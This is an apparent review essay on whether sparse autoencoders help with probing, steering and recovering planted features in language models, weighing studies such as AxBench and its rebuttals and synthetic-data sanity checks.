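One task might have suited SAEs badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets for tasks ranging from recognizing athletes' sports to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They mainly used Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, and repeated the core experiments with a Llama model and a different set of SAEs. Their baselines were five kinds of classifier on raw activations, with ten settings each. They tried SAEs of many sizes and kept those with the highest L0 because these gave the best probes.

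They wanted to know whether SAE probes would help someone who already had all the ordinary ones. For each dataset, they picked the ordinary probe with the best validation score and recorded its test score. Then they added SAE probes to the set, picked the best one again the same way, and compared the two test scores. They called this the "quiver of arrows" test, with the SAE probe as the new arrow.

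Choosing between probes by their test scores can create a false gain. Suppose an ordinary probe and an SAE probe both have a true score of 0.80, and chance shifts each measured score independently by about 0.02. Reporting the higher of the two test scores would give 0.811 on average, so having the SAE probe as an option would seem to add 0.011 even though it is no better. Choosing on validation data removes this false gain because chance errors in that data don't carry over to the test data.

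With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this. An SAE loses some information, and its supposedly meaningful latents should be most useful when an ordinary probe has trouble learning. They therefore created four more difficult conditions:

- Scarce data, with between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
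- Unbalanced classes, with between 5 and 95 percent of the examples in one class.
- Noisy labels, with up to half of the training labels flipped.
- Shifted test data on eight tasks, for example with the text translated into another language.

In the first two conditions, adding SAE probes still gave no improvement on average. In the other two, the validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe had no advantage with noisy labels and often did worse on shifted data.

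In one example, a latent that responded to the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 at finding it in English sentences but only 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. An ordinary probe trained on the same English sentences transferred better to French.

They also tested an explanation much like the fourth one on Smith and colleagues' list. On three of the shifted tasks, they had a language model rank the latents by relevance, based on their descriptions, and dropped those that looked spurious. This helped on two of the tasks, but the gains were small compared with the drop in performance they were trying to explain. They couldn't blame outdated SAEs either. Across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer ones did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance.

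### Gains that disappeared

The project's early results were encouraging for SAEs. In a blog post after a two-week research sprint, lead researchers Subhash and Josh reported that SAE probes were useful for "Absolutely something!" The best SAE probe had beaten the baselines in 27 percent of their combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35 percent of those with fewer than 34 training examples. When they flipped many of the training labels, it beat them on more than 60 percent of the datasets. They later added a note to the post that their results had become "substantially more negative".

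Subhash and Josh write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but promising results kept disappearing when they looked for a stronger baseline. Some wins on very noisy datasets had come from taking the highest test score. Once they had to choose a method on validation data, they couldn't reliably tell when the SAE probe would be better. A simple check with ordinary probes, which Nanda suggested, also found the dataset faults they had thought only SAEs could reveal.

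The third case was about how to combine information from a whole prompt. Their probes had read only the last token. When they gave the SAE probe each latent's highest value across all tokens, which is called max-pooling, it beat the baselines on 19.6 percent of datasets instead of 2.2 percent. But the ordinary probes were still reading one token. Max-pooling works badly for them, because a single number in a raw activation usually means little by itself, and taking the maximum of each number separately mixes fragments of different tokens. So Kantamneni and colleagues built an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to consult:

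score = Σₜ wₜ (v · xₜ), where wₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · xₛ)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The learned vector v measures how strongly a token suggests the concept, and q determines the weight wₜ that the token gets in the average. Adding this attention probe to the baselines reduced the SAE probes' win rate to 8.7 percent. More than half of the apparent benefit of SAEs had come from giving the whole prompt to the SAE probes but not to the baselines.

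### Why a failed rescue counts for more

A failure is stronger evidence against an idea when a correct idea would probably have passed the test. If wrong ideas always fail, and right ones fail a quick test half the time because of poor settings, one failed run lowers an idea's chance of being right from 50 to 33 percent. If the critic then tries enough repairs that a right idea would succeed 90 percent of the time, and the idea still fails, the chance drops to 9 percent.

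Critics who want a method to work usually check a disappointing result more carefully than a pleasing one, so they are more likely to report a false success than a false failure. The first blog post fits this pattern. When these critics publish a failure anyway, carelessness and hostility are poor explanations. They also tend to know the method well, so the common complaint that critics lack the skill to run it usually doesn't apply to them.

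This argument has limits here. The repairs were not independent, because most started from the same Gemma Scope SAEs and used the same layer of the same model. The two studies also overlapped, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. And researchers who want a method to succeed can still choose a poor task for testing it, which was Marks's complaint.

A reader of the second blog post raised a related objection about the choice of layer. Kantamneni and colleagues had used layer 20 for every task because ordinary probes did best there on average. The reader argued that a concept might have a clean latent in some other layer, while an ordinary probe could still detect it at layer 20 by combining many weak signals. One of the researchers called this a "fair point" but doubted that it would make a big difference.

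In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) classified text with small logic circuits that check whether particular latents are active. On 24 of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, letting the circuits use latents from all 42 layers instead of only layer 20 raised their average accuracy from 72.8 to 77.1 percent. The choice of layer can therefore matter a good deal for SAE methods, but they did not give ordinary probes the same choice. At layer 20, the best ordinary probe averaged 83.84 percent and a probe on a full SAE averaged 81.66, with the ordinary probe ahead on 21 of the 24 tasks.

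### Results in favor of SAE probes

Before either negative study, a team at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAEs. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize harmful requests related to biological weapons. They added extra biology text to the SAEs' training data and used each latent's maximum activation across the prompt. On artificial test data, the SAE classifiers did as well as classifiers trained on raw activations, or slightly better. The largest reported gap was on prompts translated into other languages or converted into computer encodings, where the SAE classifier scored 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90. On a separate "human" dataset, the raw-activation classifiers did slightly better.

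Bricken and colleagues presented this as preliminary work and noted that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that this pooling removed much of the SAEs' advantage on their own datasets. They didn't have Anthropic's data and couldn't check whether the same would happen there, so the original result may be a real exception.

The same question applies to two other positive results. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that max-pooled SAE probes outperformed raw-activation probes on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The raw probes they describe used the last token or max-pooling. They recommend SAE probes only when computing power is limited, and otherwise prefer to ask the model about the text and then probe its activations. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for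 Classifications and Transferability* (2025) also reports better classification with SAEs, but Kantamneni and colleagues point out that its baseline probes used a single token.

The best counterexample is Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), which describes probes that find names, addresses and other personal information in messages to the Japanese company Rakuten's AI agents. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained the probes on artificial data, but they had to work on real messages. Goodfire compared its SAE probes with raw probes and with attention probes, for which it tried several designs and searched extensively over hyperparameters. The SAE probes still did best on the real messages. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and outsiders can't rerun the test on Rakuten's private data, but Rakuten adopted the probes, which is some evidence that they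 worked.

Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differed, such as the large shift from artificial to real text, the need to label individual tokens, the amount of Japanese in the data, and an SAE with only eight times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, where earlier studies mostly used 32 times. Language looks like the most promising explanation, because in tests on artificial data, SAE probes beat raw ones in Japanese and in mixed text but not in English. The Japanese SAE in that comparison used the larger factor of 32, so a small SAE can't be the whole explanation. The SAE for the main test was also trained on both languages, whereas Kantamneni and Engels partly attributed their own failures on translated text to SAEs trained mostly on English. Training a bilingual SAE for their translated tasks would test this directly.

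SAEs can also help when an ordinary linear probe can't be trained because there are no labelled examples of the thing to detect. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trained detectors on safe text only, then used them to flag anything unusual. For one detection method, switching from raw activations to SAE latents raised the average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806. The negative results were about tasks with labels, so this doesn't contradict them.

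### Finding faults in the data

All the main studies found SAEs useful for inspecting datasets. In Smith and colleagues' data, only the harmless prompts contained questions. They noticed this because one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. They removed this and similar differences before running the comparison. This presumably helped the ordinary probe, which might otherwise have learned the same false clues, so the SAEs may have contributed to its near-perfect score, which they did not match. Bricken and colleagues similarly found that a latent for academic formatting strongly predicted harmless requests in their artificial data.

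Kantamneni and colleagues examined CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to bad grammar, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels did look ungrammatical. A panel of three language models disagreed with 25 percent of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences. On those disputed sentences, the latent agreed with the panel considerably more often than an ordinary probe did. But the two had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the undisputed ones. The researchers also found mislabelled sentences by checking where the ordinary probe disagreed with the labels.

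SAEs still had a practical advantage here. Descriptions of many latents were already available online, and an SAE can show several suspicious patterns at once, while an ordinary probe combines everything into one direction. Subhash and Josh think their simple check might miss a false clue that ranked second or third in importance. They suggest a benchmark in which researchers have to investigate many datasets quickly, where SAEs might do better.

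*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) turns this into a general defense. It accepts that SAEs may be worse for acting on concepts researchers have already named, and argues that their strength is discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. This defense is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it gives up the claim that Smith and colleagues tested. It also needs its own comparisons with simpler methods, because finding faults in datasets seemed to require SAEs until someone showed that an ordinary probe could do it.

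## Steering with sparse autoencoders: a benchmark and its rebuttals

Researchers also hoped to use SAEs to control what a model writes. In 2024 a team at Anthropic amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made the company's model bring up the bridge when answering unrelated questions. The demonstration made SAEs famous, but the team had not compared it with asking the model to mention the bridge. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues made that comparison for hundreds of concepts, and SAEs did badly. Two later papers attribute the poor results to how the AxBench team used the SAEs.

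### How AxBench scores a method

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from Neuronpedia, a website where language models have written short descriptions of many SAE latents. One example is "error messages related to system calls and file operations". The benchmark had four tasks, one for each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per task. Each concept was the description of an existing latent, so the SAEs always had a candidate to steer with, though this helped only if the description was right.

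To steer with a latent, the researchers added a multiple of its decoder direction to the model's activations. They drew ten ordinary instructions for each concept and generated a response to each one at 14 different strengths. GPT-4o-mini then gave every response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it included the concept (c), how well it related to the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

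score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's tests, they amplified a latent for alcohol, and the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about excessive drinking. The response scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which gives 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. In another test, they amplified a latent for China, and the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That response scored 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency but 0 for the instruction, and any zero makes the overall score zero. Weak steering leaves the concept out and strong steering makes the model ignore the question, so a method has to get the strength about right.

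The benchmark compared SAEs mainly with prompting, fine-tuning and other steering methods. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt telling the model to work the concept into its answers. The fine-tuning methods included LoRA and LoReFT, which trains small changes to the activations instead of the weights. The other steering methods used a single direction, as the SAE did. Difference-in-means finds this direction by averaging the activations on texts that contain the concept and subtracting the average on texts that don't. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented, trains a direction to detect the concept and steer towards it at the same time.

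| Model and layer | SAE | Difference-in-means | ReFT-r1 | LoRA | LoReFT | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.177 | 0.297 | 0.633 | 0.637 | 0.701 | 0.698 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.151 | 0.178 | 0.509 | 0.641 | 0.722 | 0.731 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.191 | 0.322 | 0.630 | 0.602 | 0.777 | 1.075 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.140 | 0.158 | 0.401 | 0.580 | 0.764 | 1.072 |
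| Average | 0.165 | 0.239 | 0.543 | 0.615 | 0.741 | 0.894 |

Prompting scored much higher on the larger model, while the SAE scores hardly changed. The SAEs lost to difference-in-means by a much smaller margin, with difference-in-means winning on 59 percent of concepts when a tie counts as half a win.

Wu and colleagues had already tried using labelled examples to find the latent that best detected each concept, since the descriptions on Neuronpedia might be wrong. This raised the SAEs' average AUROC for detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but their steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. They also tried clamping, which sets a latent to a fixed value instead of adding to the activations, and the average steering score dropped to 0.088. Even so, they acknowledged that the SAEs' poor results were at least partly due to the descriptions, which often pick out particular tokens and miss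 broader ideas.

### Latents that detect and latents that act

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer a reason why better detection did not improve steering. They argue that some latents mainly respond to what the model reads, others mainly affect what it writes, and few do both.

They start by projecting a latent's decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary to find the 20 tokens it promotes most. They then take the tokens in real text that activate the latent most strongly. The input score is the fraction of those tokens that are also among the 20.

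The output score measures what happens when the researcher amplifies the latent. The model reads a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and the researcher finds the token from the list that the model ranks highest as the next word. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the latent amplified − P without it

The rank usually makes little difference, since a likely token ranks near the top. If amplifying a latent for hair raises the probability of "hair" from near 0 to 0.8, the output score is about 0.8.

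One latent in an early layer had an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary" and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A latent in a later layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". Amplifying it by a suitable amount produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Wu and colleagues had chosen latents by how well they detect a concept, which could easily favor latents like the first.

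Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench's SAE test on Gemma 2 9B, leaving out latents with low output scores.

| SAE result | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Original AxBench score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun with all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of the gain appeared before they filtered anything. At layer 31, the rerun with all latents accounts for three-quarters of the total gain. The filter itself raised the score by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31.

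Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the higher starting point. They drew their instructions from a different mix of datasets and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. The order of the arithmetic is another likely cause. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three scores for each response, then averages the results. Arad and colleagues first averaged each score over a concept's five test responses and then took the harmonic mean, which can raise the result but never lower it. Suppose one fluent response includes the concept but ignores the question, scoring 2, 0 and 2, and another answers the question but leaves out the concept, scoring 0, 2 and 2. Under AxBench's rule both get zero, so the average is zero. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2, with a harmonic mean of 1.2, although neither response did what the researcher wanted.

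Arad and colleagues compared their new SAE scores with AxBench's published scores for the other methods, which they did not rerun. Their statement that SAEs beat every other steering method at layer 31 therefore depends on comparing results scored in two different ways.

The filter also drops a concept from the average if its latent has a low output score, so the SAE does not need another way to steer towards that concept. A method that scored 1 on half the concepts and 0 on the rest would go from an average of 0.5 to 1 if we dropped the failures, without steering any better. The published scores for prompting and LoRA cover all 500 concepts.

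However, the output score did predict which latents would work, and computing it took about six seconds per latent and required no labelled data. In a separate test, Arad and colleagues removed the same number of latents at random as a control and found no significant improvement. That test counted how often the promoted tokens appeared in the output, which is close to what the output score measures, so the AxBench result is better evidence. The objection that many of AxBench's latents were poor choices for steering is probably right. It explains some of the SAEs' low score, but much less than a threefold improvement would suggest.

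### New labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen tried to fix the labels as well. They took posts from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they predicted that a tag applied to a post if the latent was active on more than some share of the post's tokens. They then looked for pairs of latents and tags where these predictions matched the users' tags well. After dropping tags with too few posts and latents with low output scores, they kept the 50 best pairs.

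On several forums, steering with these latents scored around 0.6, about the same as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still did better, so the second half of their title, *Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, overstates their results. In the text, they more modestly call the work a partial rebuttal.

This experiment differs from AxBench in several ways at once.

| What changed | Wu and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
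|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 per task, sampled from Neuronpedia | Stack Exchange tags that matched a latent well |
| Labels | Descriptions by language models | Tags by forum users |
| Choice of latents | The latent with that description | The best matches, after filtering by output score |
| Strengths tried | 14, compared on 5 instructions | 20, compared on 15 instructions at a time |
| Way of steering | Adding a direction | Clamping a latent |
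| Layers of Gemma 2 9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |

Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on the new concepts, but not LoRA or difference-in-means. Prompting's score clearly improved, possibly because "baseball" is easier for a model to understand than a long machine-written description. If the new concepts were easier for every method, then the SAE's score on easy concepts only matched LoRA's score on hard ones. As a hypothetical example, if the switch added 0.2 to every method's score, LoRA would now score about 0.8, still well above the SAE.

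The choice of concepts also favored the SAE, because the test included a tag only if some latent already detected it well. A user can prompt for any topic, including those for which the SAE has no good latent.

In further tests, they steered with 100 random latents under the old Neuronpedia descriptions and found scores largely consistent with AxBench's, so clamping and a finer choice of strengths are unlikely to explain most of the improvement. Sparser SAEs made little difference, and filtering by output score helped only modestly. The choice of latents mattered more. The latents their method had chosen still steered better than random ones when paired with Neuronpedia's descriptions, even without the output-score filter.

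The new labels probably helped too. With Neuronpedia's descriptions, prompting was well ahead of steering at including the concept, and with the new labels this gap mostly closed. If the new labels were just easier for the judge to recognize, both methods should have benefited. But no single test separates the effect of better labels from that of easier concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen were careful about their own tuning. They developed the method on one layer and seven of the forums, and kept the other layer and forums for testing. They also report that they could not steer a Llama model well with a different set of SAEs. The setup could again be at fault, but so far their method has worked on only one model.

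They also raise a possible fault in the measure. The judge sometimes gave a concept score of 0 to text that was clearly related to the label. For instance, when a latent for Spain was amplified, the model wrote a Spanish comment inside some code, and the judge gave it no credit. In a small trial, Danish students were somewhat more generous than the judge on some scores, but the trial found no clear bias for or against any method. Prompting scored above 1 with the same kind of judge, so the measure can detect success, though it may miss some subtler effects of steering.

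### One strength or many

The two papers disagree about what the original experiment did. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, AxBench used a single steering strength, chosen on held-out instructions, for every latent. This would be a serious flaw, because latents need different amounts of amplification. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate strength for each latent and present this as an improvement.

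But Wu and colleagues write that they chose the best factor "independently for every concept". For each concept, they compared the 14 factors on five of the ten instructions and reported the score on the other five. They also plot how the best factors were distributed across concepts, which would be pointless if all concepts had shared one factor. The steering strength was the factor multiplied by the latent's largest recorded activation, so even a shared factor would have given different latents different strengths. Arad and colleagues, who repeated the SAE experiment, also describe choosing a factor for each concept.

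The rebuttal appears to be mistaken on this point, as anyone can confirm in AxBench's public code. The remaining complaint is that five responses are a small sample for choosing among 14 strengths, so the team may sometimes have picked a poor one. Difference-in-means had the same limitation and still scored higher.

### Whether a prompt is a fair rival

Some complain that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train models to follow instructions. This complaint is strongest if steering is a research tool. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" and doubt that it is very useful in finished products, but see its value in research. If amplifying a latent labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label is probably right, and the latent is not just responding to some quirk of the texts used to label it.

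A prompt is the wrong baseline for that purpose, since it reveals nothing about a latent. But people had also promoted steering as a way to control models, and for that it has to be better than prompting in some respect. Wu and colleagues mention that users can get around prompts with jailbreaks, tricks that make a model ignore its instructions. Steering might be harder to get around. AxBench did not include users who were trying to defeat the control, so SAEs could do worse than prompting on its ordinary instructions and still be worth using against hostile ones. Showing this would require testing both methods against the same jailbreaks.

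Leaving prompting aside, the SAEs still lost to difference-in-means and ReFT-r1. All three methods change the same activations in the same model, which was not trained more for one kind of direction than another. Defenders could reasonably object that the other two methods used 144 labelled examples per concept and the SAEs used none, but this objection makes the rebuttal's use of labels harder to defend.

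### What is left of the unsupervised advantage

The SAE's main advantage is that it needs no labels, and Jørgensen and Hansen gave up part of that advantage by using tagged posts to choose which latents to steer with. Someone with enough tagged posts about baseball to find the right latent could also use them to compute a difference-in-means direction. Wu and colleagues estimate that ReFT-r1 would cost less than a cent per concept. Neither rebuttal made the obvious comparison, which is to give all these methods the same Stack Exchange posts and the same 20 strengths.

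Arad and colleagues' output score needs no labelled examples, so it keeps more of the original advantage. A user would still need a correct description of the latent and a way to choose the steering strength.

Commenting on the dispute in 2026, AxBench co-author Christopher Potts doubted that SAE research was ever as unsupervised as its advocates suggest. He thinks researchers adjust the training until the concepts they expect appear, which is informal supervision. An SAE also has a fixed number of latents, so if a concept is missing, we can't tell whether the language model lacks it or the SAE failed to find it. Potts estimates that the computing to train the Gemma Scope SAEs would cost over $200,000, and argues that training thousands of small supervised models would often be cheaper.

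Potts co-wrote the paper that reported the original result and works on rival methods, so he is not neutral. But he also criticizes those rivals, warning that powerful methods of this kind can find apparent structure even in random networks. He thinks the field embraced SAEs in 2024 without enough evidence and then dropped them just as abruptly in 2025, though the evidence showed only that they worked poorly for certain tasks.

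### Steering with many latents

AxBench and both rebuttals steered with one latent at a time. Later work combines many, which might suit SAEs better if an SAE splits a broad concept into several narrow latents. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied methods that score latents on labelled examples of wanted and unwanted text and combine the highest-scoring ones. They kept the top 50 latents and replaced the next 50 with random ones from ranks 50 to 150. Some of their 32 random choices steered better than the original top 100. A few would probably have done so by luck, but they also improved steering systematically by adding latents whose directions were similar to those of the top ones.

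The gains varied. On the task of stopping Llama 2 7B from writing toxic text, one selection method's success rate rose from 80.8 to 85.3 percent, but on Gemma 2 2B it rose only from 73.77 to 73.79 percent. Even without the added latents, this method did better than a difference-in-means direction, which scored 67.9 percent on Llama and 70.8 percent on Gemma. These results challenge AxBench's ranking of the two approaches, because both approaches used labelled data. On a third task, where Gemma had to choose between conflicting sources of knowledge, difference-in-means stayed slightly ahead of every SAE method. Liu and colleagues did not compare any of these methods with prompting.

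Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, did compare steering with a prompt. The task was to write a discussion question of one of seven types, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives. With 100 latents at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, steering produced the intended type more often than the prompt did for five of the seven types. For questions about how far something applies, steering succeeded 92.5 percent of the time and the prompt 25.5 percent.

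This is the best result for SAE steering against a prompt in these studies, but here the prompt may have been the neglected baseline. Morise built the steering directions from at least 10,000 example questions of each type. The reported score for each type is the best from 34 combinations (17 strengths and two settings of another hyperparameter), although the negative strengths were unlikely to win. Prompting succeeded 25.5 percent of the time here but at least 75 percent of the time on every other type, which suggests that the instruction described this type badly. On a Llama model, prompting led by 85.5 percent to 44.0 on questions about causes. A fairer test would try a similar number of prompts, some with example questions, and choose the best prompt and the best steering settings on topics excluded from the final score.

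## Synthetic data and random controls: checking the method and the measure

In the disputes over probing and steering, nobody knew which concepts the language model used. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating artificial activations. They choose a set of directions, called planted features, add a few together to form each activation, and train an SAE on the results. Then they compare the directions the SAE learned with the ones they planted.

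This rules out the excuse that the activations are not sums of concept directions. If an SAE still doesn't find the directions, its design or training must be poor, unless the task was impossible.

Random controls test the measure. A researcher replaces supposedly learned values with random numbers and runs the same evaluation. If the score hardly changes, it didn't depend much on the learning.

### Why too low an L0 gives the wrong concepts

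Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used planted features to test what happens when a researcher chooses the wrong L0. Their larger artificial model has 50 features in a 100-dimensional space, all at right angles to one another. On average 11 are active at once, and some tend to occur together while others tend not to. They trained SAEs on this data with L0s of 5, 11 and 18.

At 11, the SAE recovered the planted features exactly. At 18, it learned many of them correctly but blended others. At 5, every latent blended several features.

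The cause is the reconstruction loss, which a blend can lower even if the two features sometimes occur apart. In an invented example, features A and B each have strength 1. Both are active on 60 percent of tokens, A alone on 10 percent, B alone on 10 percent and neither on the rest, so the true L0 is 1.4. The SAE, however, is allowed only one active latent per token. With the correct dictionary, it has to leave out one feature whenever both are present, which gives a loss of 1 on those tokens and 0.6 on average. If it keeps the latent for A but replaces the one for B with an equal blend of A and B, it reconstructs those tokens perfectly. The only loss is then 0.5 on tokens where B appears alone. The average loss falls to 0.05, although the SAE no longer has a latent for B.

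Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the same effect in their 50-feature model. They built an SAE with exactly the right directions, limited it to an L0 of 5 and compared it with the one they had trained at 5. The trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, and the correct one 4.88. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and at low L0 they would reject a correct SAE on this basis.

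They also proved that this isn't specific to one dataset. Their first theorem shows that when L0 is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary does not minimize the expected reconstruction error. A second theorem shows that it isn't even a local minimum, because some small step towards blending always lowers the error. Training will therefore move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. In a smaller model with five features and a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE at the correct solution with its L0 set to 1.8, and it ended up blending features.

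Negatively correlated features also cause problems, because the latent for one picks up a negative component of the other. A latent for French poetry, for example, might contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature. Raising L0 later in training doesn't fully correct this. An SAE that started at an L0 of 2 and moved gradually to 11 still ended with many wrong features, while one that started at 20 and moved down learned the right ones.

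### Does a better L0 rescue SAEs on real models?

The true L0 of a real language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of blending that they could measure without knowing the features. Latents that contain parts of the same features should point in more similar directions, so the researchers averaged the absolute cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions align, over all pairs of latents. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

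They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell much below 200, and probes that used a few latents also did best at around 200. The agreement is fairly good evidence, since only the probing score depends on labels. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which would make them too sparse. But the overlap is more useful for ruling out low values than for finding the best one. At one layer of Gemma, it stayed almost flat over a wide range of L0 values.

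This defense of SAEs against the negative probing results identifies a faulty setting, gives a reason for the fault and shows that changing the setting helps, but its main experiments compare SAEs only with other SAEs. They use the collection of datasets on which Kantamneni and colleagues had found ordinary probes ahead, but they don't show whether an SAE with an L0 of 200 matches those probes. Kantamneni and colleagues had already used the SAEs with the highest L0, and those still lost, so a low L0 is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It could still be part of it, because they chose the highest L0 in a public collection rather than training an SAE at the right one.

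### Two explanations that point in opposite directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a low L0 also helps explain why SAEs steered so badly in AxBench. If a latent is a blend of concepts, amplifying it pushes the model towards several at once, including combinations that never occur in real text. The blend can also include a negative amount of a concept, which may have no meaning in the model.

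In their rebuttal of AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen raise the opposite possibility, that L0 was too high. They point out that the benchmark used SAEs with a high L0, and they got better results from SAEs with an L0 of about 10 or 11. Both teams may be describing the same SAEs, since an L0 that is high for that collection can still be low compared with 200. But the two explanations imply opposite predictions about whether raising or lowering L0 would improve steering.

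The case for a low L0 comes from *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), in which Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three language models at six levels of L0, from about 50 to 820. They scored each SAE on how well a language model could describe its latents and on steering, then used Kendall's coefficient to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. The coefficient is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair. It was 0.54 among the SAEs with an L0 of about 50, 0.18 at 160 and slightly negative at 520.

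A coefficient of 0.54 means that the rankings agreed on roughly 77 percent of pairs. It would still be high if every SAE with an L0 of 50 steered badly but the ones that were easier to describe steered slightly less badly, so it doesn't show that SAEs with a low L0 steer well. Wang and colleagues also didn't test any SAEs as sparse as those in the rebuttal.

Direct comparisons favor neither explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen repeated their experiment with SAEs of higher L0 and found little difference, so they did not conclude that L0 was to blame. Their result also fits poorly with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's explanation, because SAEs with an L0 of 10 should be full of blends, yet some of their latents steered fairly well. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports a test of 13 SAEs with different L0s at one layer of a Gemma model. Neither L0 nor reconstruction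 quality consistently predicted how well steering blocked jailbreaks without making the model less useful.

Blending may still harm most latents. Jørgensen and Hansen selected latents that closely matched a topic, and these may have been the least blended ones. A latent that is mostly "baseball" could also steer towards baseball despite some impurities. A proper test would be to train SAEs that differ only in L0, then steer towards the same concepts with each, trying the same number of strengths. Wang and colleagues already have steering scores for 90 suitable SAEs, so averaging those scores at each L0 would be an easy start.

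### The right L0 and still the wrong features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave their SAEs the correct L0 from the start, and most still failed. The synthetic data had 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space, so the feature directions had to overlap. In the simple version of the test, every feature was equally common and about 20 were active at a time. The SAEs matched the data, with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20.

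In a harder version, the most common features appeared in about 6 percent of the activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

| Design | How it keeps latents sparse | Recovered, equally common features | Recovered, common and rare features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps the 20 strongest latents for each activation | 99.9% | 43% |
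| BatchTopK | Keeps an average of 20 across a batch | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each latent | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Trains smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three designs that failed the simple test still explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations, which many researchers would consider a reasonable reconstruction. This failure can't be the one Chanin and Garriga-Alonso described, since L0 was correct and the features occurred independently.

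TopK's success is a positive control. TopK met the cutoff of 0.8 on the same data, so the task was possible and the measure could register success. Without that result, a defender could argue that the cutoff was too strict or that nobody could separate 3,200 directions in so small a space. The result also shows that an SAE can find planted features, so the failures count against three designs, or the way the team trained them, and not against SAEs in general.

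The control doesn't show whether the training was at fault. Korznikov and colleagues matched the dictionary size and L0 to the data, but they don't describe tuning the learning rate or training length separately for each design. They suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit leaves fewer alternative solutions. That is plausible but untested, and the other designs might have needed different settings. BatchTopK did learn all 50 of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's features, although those were much easier to separate.

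There is also no positive control for the rare features in the harder version. TopK missed more than half of all the features, and perhaps no method could have learned the rarest ones from the data available. A critic could fairly ask for longer training.

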